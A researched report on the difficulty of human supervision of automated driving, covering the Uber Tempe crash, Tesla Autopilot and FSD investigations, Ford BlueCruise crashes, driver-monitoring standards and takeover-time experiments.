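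The software could have predicted the crossing from the pedestrian's movements only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Yet the company trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The car reported no sensor or system fault on the trip, and the failure was silent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

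### A delay without a warning

Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or changing the braking more abruptly than its limits allowed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over.

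However, the software did not alert the operator when the delay started, so Vasquez had to recognise the emergency herself during a second in which the car covered about 60 feet. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the software would brake as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

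The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help the operator. The NTSB's preliminary report, which Fortune quoted in 2018, had said that the system "is not designed to alert the operator", but the final report corrects this.

Uber's car did warn of other problems, with an early alert before it left the mapped area and another if a sensor failed. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But when the software misread the road, the design required her to act without an alert.

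The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact and needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. A driver who first saw Herzberg on the straight would therefore have had just under two seconds to start braking, and one who saw her when the radar detected her would have had about 3.5 seconds. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. In a police test four nights later, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, although he knew somebody would be there.

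This calculation may make the design look safer than it was, because it is based on how a driver would respond. A driver who sees a pedestrian brakes, but a safety operator also has to decide whether the software has detected her and is about to brake. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator who waited one second to see what the car would do could use up half the available time.

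Volvo's system might have prevented the crash even with Vasquez looking down. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, recreated the crash scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

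### An unwatched operator

According to the NTSB, video from a camera facing Vasquez shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

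Investigators concluded that Vasquez was watching her phone. Her account with a video service had streamed a television show from before the car left the garage until after the crash. She told them that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, on her knee.

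When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other, the event tagger, sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for a single operator, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg, and would almost certainly have noticed that a television show was playing.

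Uber's managers could also have noticed it, because they had the video. They told investigators that they checked recordings infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its written policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

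### Why sustained watching fails

Psychologists had known for decades that people are poor at this kind of job. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed targets on long watches. He published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a clock-like dial in 100 steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the volunteer had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. The decline disappeared when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display comes from this line of research.

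Uber's shifts were long by comparison. Before the crash, the company required operators to take a break after four and a half hours of continuous driving and recommended one every two and a half hours.

Mackworth's volunteers had no machine to rely on, so Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's (1993) *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* is a useful comparison, because it covers people watching automation that usually works. In the first experiment, 24 people used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on target, managed the fuel and watched a set of engine gauges. Automation corrected most faults shown on the gauges, but people had to notice and correct the ones it missed. The automation was equally reliable throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability rose or fell every ten minutes. People with variable automation caught about 82% of its failures,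 but those with constant automation caught only about 33%. In a second experiment, 16 people only watched the gauges, and they caught nearly all of the failures.

Automation complacency is the usual term for checking a system less than one should because it has worked so far. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in automation that rarely fails. This creates a difficulty for developers, since better software gives the operator less reason to monitor it.

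The second experiment suggests that an operator should have one task, but Uber added tagging to the job of watching the road. The tablet can't explain this crash, however, because Vasquez had not used it for 19 minutes. A gradual loss of vigilance doesn't fit well either, because Mackworth's volunteers missed things while trying to watch the dial, whereas Vasquez's stream was running before she reached the public road. Complacency built up over 73 uneventful trips seems more likely, though nobody can establish her reasons from a video.

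The laboratory tasks were also easier in one respect, because participants had something to catch every few minutes. A safety operator may go many hours without meeting anything the software cannot handle.

### Misconduct or a badly designed job

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

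Prosecutors took no action against Uber. Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. She doubted that the video of the collision showed what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, and recommended that an expert analyse it.

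Local prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her conviction was for an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that, with no second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

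There is a strong case that this was misconduct. Vasquez knew the phone policy and had trained for jaywalking pedestrians. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a feature about her, describes a poster in Uber's garage that warned drivers not to look at their phones. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that police called the crash "entirely avoidable". Research on vigilance shows that people sometimes fail to keep watch even when they try, but that does not excuse starting a television show.

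The website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by emphasising how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. This goes a little too far, because the NTSB can consistently hold that her inattention was the immediate cause and that Uber should have expected it. But listing her failure first does make the company's decisions look secondary. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, put more weight on those decisions in a separate statement. He called the crash predictable and saw complacency in Uber's decision to remove the second person because testing was going so well.

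Herzberg would probably have survived if the operator had been attentive, or if Volvo's braking had been switched on, even with the operator inattentive. Both failures mattered, but Uber had far more control over its car than over where an unsupervised employee looked on her 74th trip. Its records also showed that Vasquez was not the only operator to use a phone. The criminal case had to decide what Vasquez was guilty of, but for anyone designing the next test programme, the evidence favours treating the role as badly designed, because a new operator would face the same long stretches with nothing to do. Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the work was for its drivers, according to Streetsblog USA, an advocacy outlet.

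### Safety operators since the crash

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. It had changed the radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It had also removed the one-second delay, and the software now kept an object's previous positions when its class changed. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a manager. Operators could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat and had to take a break after two. The NTSB welcomed these changes, but considered them only a start. The driving was also much easier, since Uber had limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

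Safety operators now have even less to do in some test cars. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), Consumer Watchdog analysed California's records of disengagements, which occur when a test car's automation hands over control or a person takes it. In 2025, Nuro averaged 646 miles between disengagements, Waymo 19,234 and Zoox 60,682. At an average of 25 mph, a Nuro operator would see one every 26 hours and a Waymo operator one every 770 hours, or more than four months of full-time driving. Consumer Watchdog campaigns against Uber's plans, and the figures are a poor measure of safety because a developer can reduce disengagements by letting the software continue in riskier situations. But they give a rough idea of how long an operator may have to watch before a disengagement.

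Some developers have since taken the operator out of the car. Gil (2026) reported in *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* that Uber, Nuro and the carmaker Lucid had begun testing robotaxis without safety drivers on public roads around San Francisco, and expected to open a commercial service in early 2027.

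## Tesla Autopilot and systems that check the driver's attention

Uber paid and trained Vasquez to supervise its software. Someone who buys a car with a Level 2 system takes on much the same job, unpaid and usually with no training beyond the owner's manual. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes, possibly without warning. This arrangement suits carmakers because the driver remains responsible. Some that tried Level 3 have gone back to Level 2.

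The best-known Level 2 system is Autopilot, which Tesla introduced in 2015. It combines adaptive cruise control (Traffic-Aware Cruise Control) with steering that keeps the car in its lane (Autosteer). Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which turns at junctions, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Despite the name, FSD is also Level 2.

### Tesla's case and its crash figures

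Tesla argues that an attentive driver and a car that watches in every direction are safer together than the driver alone, because the car doesn't get tired and the driver can handle what the software cannot. In September 2026, Tesla also began to reverse these roles. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster*, FSD can switch itself on while a person is driving if a collision is imminent and emergency braking may not be enough, or if the driver is badly distracted. The person then drives and the car acts as the fallback, so the person doesn't have to monitor a machine. Tesla has not published how often it expects the feature to step in or how it will deal with false alarms.

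For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one every 993,000 miles for Tesla drivers not using it. Tesla gave the US average as one every 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that driving a Tesla with Autopilot is more than six times as safe as driving one without it.

Crash rates per mile for Autopilot and for the average American car are not directly comparable. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and they tend to take over when the driving becomes difficult. The average American car is also older than the average Tesla. A fair test would compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads.

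Tesla also misses some crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the regulator's account of its Autopilot crash analysis, explains that Tesla learns of crashes from data the car sends wirelessly, mostly when an airbag or similar device has deployed. Only 18% of police-reported US crashes involve an airbag deployment, and a car with no signal or a broken antenna can't send the data.

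Comparisons between carmakers have the opposite problem, because Tesla learns of crashes that another company might miss. Most of its competitors rely on customers to report crashes. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

Tesla's safety figures became a political issue in Europe in June 2026. Reuters reported that Tesla had given them to Dutch and Swedish regulators while seeking approval for FSD, and that 10 of the 11 traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised them (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). The Dutch minister declined to reopen the approval. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, denied that Tesla had given it misleading data (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). Tesla's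 figures can't establish that Autopilot is safe, but none of this shows that it is dangerous.

### What the US regulator found

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot ran into emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. By the end of August 2023, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation.

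NHTSA sorted the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. In 145, the car lost grip, often on a wet road, and left its lane. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently overridden Autosteer by accident, by turning the wheel too hard, so nobody was steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

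The frontal collisions are the most informative about supervision. For 109 of them, investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and for more than ten in 19. At 70 mph, a car covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

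These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, which at the time mainly measured force on the steering wheel. A driver could apply that force without looking at the road.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". It found that Autopilot did a lot of the driving while demanding little of the driver. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring by themselves. NHTSA objected to the name as well, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors use words such as "assist".

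NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes. This is good evidence that Tesla's checks did not keep drivers attentive. But it does not show that Autopilot crashes more often than human drivers do, because NHTSA studied crashes rather than crash rates, and drivers without automation also crash while looking at their phones.

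### The December 2023 recall

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States on 12 December 2023. It did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, but carried out the recall voluntarily. The remedy was a software update, which Tesla sent to the cars over the air. NHTSA described its five parts in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

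1. An optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk. With this setting, a driver who overrides the steering by accident also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
2. Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
3. Closer monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot.
4. A one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has forced out of Autopilot three or five times, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera.
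5. Larger warnings, higher on the central screen, in two of the models.

By the end of 2025, nearly 99% of the recalled cars, 2,007,492 in all, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). On the day it closed its investigation in April 2024, NHTSA opened another, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), to find out whether the update worked. It had already counted 20 crashes in updated cars, spread across the same three groups. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between updated and older cars. The single-pull setting, the part of the update meant to stop drivers from confusing the two modes, was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again while driving.

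Twenty crashes in a fleet of two million cannot show whether the update reduced the crash rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the update, which would make a comparison possible. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline gives no outcome for this second inquiry.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A regulator can ask whether a design invites misuse without deciding who is to blame for a particular crash, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for one. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the main facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

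The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, and another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding, looking for his phone, and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. This is a strong argument about the immediate cause. The plaintiffs argue on appeal that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A driver who thinks the car will brake for obstacles has less reason to keep watching the road when he drops his phone.

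The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $130 million based on Tesla's share. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

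The appeal was still undecided on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash. If the verdict stands, a carmaker can bear part of the cost of a Level 2 crash even when the driver was plainly not supervising. The verdict still assigns two-thirds of the blame to the driver, who had agreed to watch the road.

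### How a car checks its driver

Level 2 systems depend on the driver's attention, so most now include a driver monitoring system that checks for signs of it. The oldest method uses a sensor in the steering column to measure torque, the twisting force on the wheel. The sensor is cheap and works in the dark. But it may not detect a hand resting still on the wheel, and it may register a weight hung from the rim as a hand.

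Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face. Software finds the position of the head and, if the eyes are visible, estimates the direction of gaze. It then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. Ford's system counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windscreen zone.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
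| Steering torque | Hands off the wheel for some time | A driver looking elsewhere; a still hand; a weight on the wheel |
| Head tracking | A head turned away or dropped forward | Eyes that move while the head stays still |
| Eye tracking | Glances away from the road; closed eyes, if the software looks for them | Eyes behind sunglasses; a phone in line with the road; a driver thinking about something else |

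Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera to check the driver's attention since 2024. According to its manual, camera monitoring does not work if something covers the lens, if the light is poor, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Digital Trends mentions reports of owners fooling the camera with plastic doll heads.

When the system classifies the driver as inattentive, it starts a sequence of alerts. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the sequence in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. After the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds, the car shows a warning and usually sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the warning is only visual at first, and the chime follows three seconds later. A continuous sound and a vibration come next. If the driver still doesn't look up,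 the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane markings.

A lockout, such as Tesla's one-week suspension, works over a longer period by giving drivers a reason to avoid repeated warnings. The controlled stop is for a driver who may be asleep or ill, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

None of these measures improves the car's detection of what is on the road. A monitoring system can alert a driver to look up without being able to identify the hazard, and the car may be about to hit something it has not detected.

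### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail. In early 2024, two Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the collisions.

In San Antonio on 24 February, a Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford swerved around it, and the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The monitoring system recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

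| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, yet the system classified him as attentive throughout. A 0.2-second glance at the road reset its five-second timer. He had received two alerts in the previous half minute, the second eight seconds before the crash. NTSB investigators estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

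In Philadelphia on 3 March, the Ford hit two cars that had stopped in the left lane of a motorway. It was travelling at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Alcohol had impaired its driver, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. The system recorded her as looking at the windscreen for five seconds, but a camera image shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car. When he looked straight at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded that he was looking at the road.

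The cars' own limits made the drivers' attention more important. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never seen moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect current versions of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react reliably in conditions like these. Drivers were therefore the only protection against this hazard, but the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. It warned only in general terms that the cruise control could not avoid crashes.

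The NTSB's probable-cause findings listed the drivers' failings first, as in the Uber case. They were distraction and overreliance on the automation in both crashes, along with impairment in Philadelphia. The contributing factors included the failure of Ford's system to detect the Honda in San Antonio and the poor integration of Ford's speed control with BlueCruise in Philadelphia. A Ford spokesperson quoted by ArcaMax replied that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism that the system worked as designed but the design was not good enough. The NTSB did credit Ford with restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads and tracking the driver's gaze.

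Better software could have caught some of this. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings in Europe, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings:

| Situation | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Detected at 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Glance at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
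| Phone at the top of the wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | System must detect it |

By the NTSB's estimate, the San Antonio driver had exceeded the limit of 10 seconds in 30. A system that met this standard would probably have warned him again before the crash. He might not have responded, though, since he had already gone back to the screen after two alerts.

### Looking without responding

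Drivers can look at a hazard and do nothing about it, a problem that even a perfect eye tracker would not solve. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Participants supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes while following another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond.

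Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Telling drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it did not prevent this. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, some drivers evidently expected it to deal with the object and realised too late that it would not.

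A test track may exaggerate the effect, because volunteers can reasonably assume that researchers will not let them get hurt. Most of the drivers avoided the object. But a failure rate of more than a quarter among people who were watching the road is far too high when the driver is the only safeguard against a collision. A camera tracking their eyes would not have identified the drivers who failed, because they were looking at the road.

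Studies of everyday driving suggest that attention also declines as people get used to a system. For *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent 20 people cars with driver assistance. Reagan and several of the colleagues worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. After a month with Volvo's lane-centring system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

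In another IIHS study, from 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers learned from the warnings how long they could be inattentive before the next one, and fitted other activities into the gaps.

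Owners may not think of themselves as supervisors. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% with Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

IIHS began rating the safeguards on partially automated driving systems in March 2024. It looked at how well each system monitors the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly alerts escalate, what happens if the driver does not respond, and whether other safety features must be on. Of the first 14 systems, 11 were rated poor, the lowest rating, including Autopilot, FSD and BlueCruise. Two were marginal, one from Lexus was acceptable, and none was good. The ratings assess the design of the safeguards, not crash records, and NTSB noted that IIHS and Consumer Reports, which also rates these systems, disagreed about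 some of the same cars.

Another approach is to keep the driver involved in the steering. Research cited by the NTSB found that when the driver and car share the steering, the car stays less precisely in the middle of its lane but the driver is more engaged. A driver who has to steer a little has a better idea of what is going on. However, this makes the automation less convenient, and convenience is much of what the customer is paying for.

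### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets common rules for what it calls driver control assistance systems, which are Level 2. Countries that apply it, including those in the European Union, approve each system under these rules before carmakers sell it. The United States does not apply the regulation, so carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes if it finds a defect.

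Under the regulation, the system must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. At normal driving speeds, it must prompt a driver who has looked away for five seconds to look back, and escalate its warnings if that has no effect. If the driver still does not respond, the car must come to a controlled stop. After repeated or prolonged inattention, the system must stay off for the rest of the journey. Later amendments allow hands-free driving in some conditions.

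The manufacturer must also design the system to discourage overreliance, describe its abilities without exaggeration, and report serious safety events to the authorities. These rules address several of NHTSA's complaints about Autopilot before a car reaches the road. They do not solve the problem Victor and colleagues found, because a driver who watches the road and expects the car to brake can pass every check. The five-second limit is also no stricter than Ford's was in San Antonio.

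### Full Self-Driving in late 2026

Supervising FSD is harder than supervising Autopilot because FSD drives in cities, where more can go wrong and there is less time to correct it. NHTSA has two investigations into FSD. The first concerns poor visibility, such as in sun glare or dust. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars and can lead to a recall. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. FSD also either failed to detect that its cameras could not see properly or alerted the driver only immediately before impact, so the failure was silent to the driver until then, if not throughout.

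The second investigation, which began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars, concerns traffic violations. According to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, NHTSA started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, cars using FSD entered a junction on a red light.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that it was engaged. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified the three crashes from federal records, which list one of the two systems as engaged in each. Redactions in the records make it hard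 for outsiders to judge what the software did.

Tesla has meanwhile asked less of its American drivers. It has not required hands on the wheel since it switched to camera monitoring in 2024, and it has since relaxed its reminders, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. When a customer asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said it depended on the surrounding traffic. Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every state. It is also hard to see how a driver could keep judging the traffic while typing.

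In Europe, by contrast, Tesla has had to make its system stricter. The RDW approved FSD for the Netherlands in April 2026, and drivers there may take their hands off the wheel as long as they stay attentive. In November, the RDW approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, and a lower speed margin. Drivers could previously let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but the maximum is now 10%, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). Germany had asked for both changes. Another Dutch update adds earlier attention warnings and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. By then, ten other European countries had recognised the Dutch approval.

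Approval across the European Union needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The states may vote on 15 December 2026, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels.

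## Experiments on how quickly drivers take back control

The user of a Level 3 car may look away from the road, so the car's safety depends partly on how long a person needs to stop reading and start driving. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma estimated in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (2021) that researchers had published at least 200 experiments on this. In urgent situations, people respond within a few seconds on average. Some take much longer, and a person who has taken hold of the wheel may not be driving well yet.

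### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments copy the design of *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), a driving simulator study at BMW. Thirty-two BMW employees rode on a simulated three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visually demanding task, half on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. Gold and colleagues told them that the system was flawless and that they did not need to monitor it unless it prompted them.

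After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the instrument panel. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash that blocked the lane. At their current speed, half of the participants were 5 seconds from the crash and the other half were 7 seconds from it. Researchers call this interval the time budget. The participants could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, though they had to check that themselves. Another 17 people drove the same road manually and got no alert.

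| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automation (mean) | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand (mean) | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

The acceleration figures combine braking and turning, and measure how violent the manoeuvre was. After exclusions, the table covers 28 people in the automated car and 13 who drove by hand, of whom only five were in the 5-second condition. These groups are very small for a paper that became a model for so many others.

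### From the alert to normal driving

After the alert, the driver has to look up, move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, work out what is happening, and act. When drivers have 5 to 7 seconds to take over, they usually look at the road within one second and touch the wheel within two. "Takeover time" is normally measured from the alert to the first deliberate input. Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate if it turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%, because smaller movements only steady the car.

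Studies differ in when they stop timing the driver's response. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) use the same thresholds in their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, but note that other researchers stop timing at the first physical contact with the controls. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026), timing stops when the driver presses a button marked "takeover". Pressing a button requires no understanding of the road, so these times are not comparable with Gold's.

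Understanding the scene is the hardest part of a takeover to measure, because no sensor registers it. Researchers infer it from mirror checks and from how sensible the manoeuvre is. Drivers can also take control before they understand the scene. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance?*, between 17.9% and 25.6% of participants who had no advance notice pressed the takeover key before they looked back at the road, so for a moment neither they nor the car was monitoring it. When the car had first issued a request to start monitoring, fewer than 2.6% did this. The earlier request is a simple remedy, but the car must detect the problem even sooner.

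Drivers take even longer to return to normal driving. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), the car's speed dropped at the takeover, rose again, and settled only about eight seconds afterwards. At 120 km/h, a car covers 267 metres in eight seconds.

### People use the time they have

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of this research. It covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

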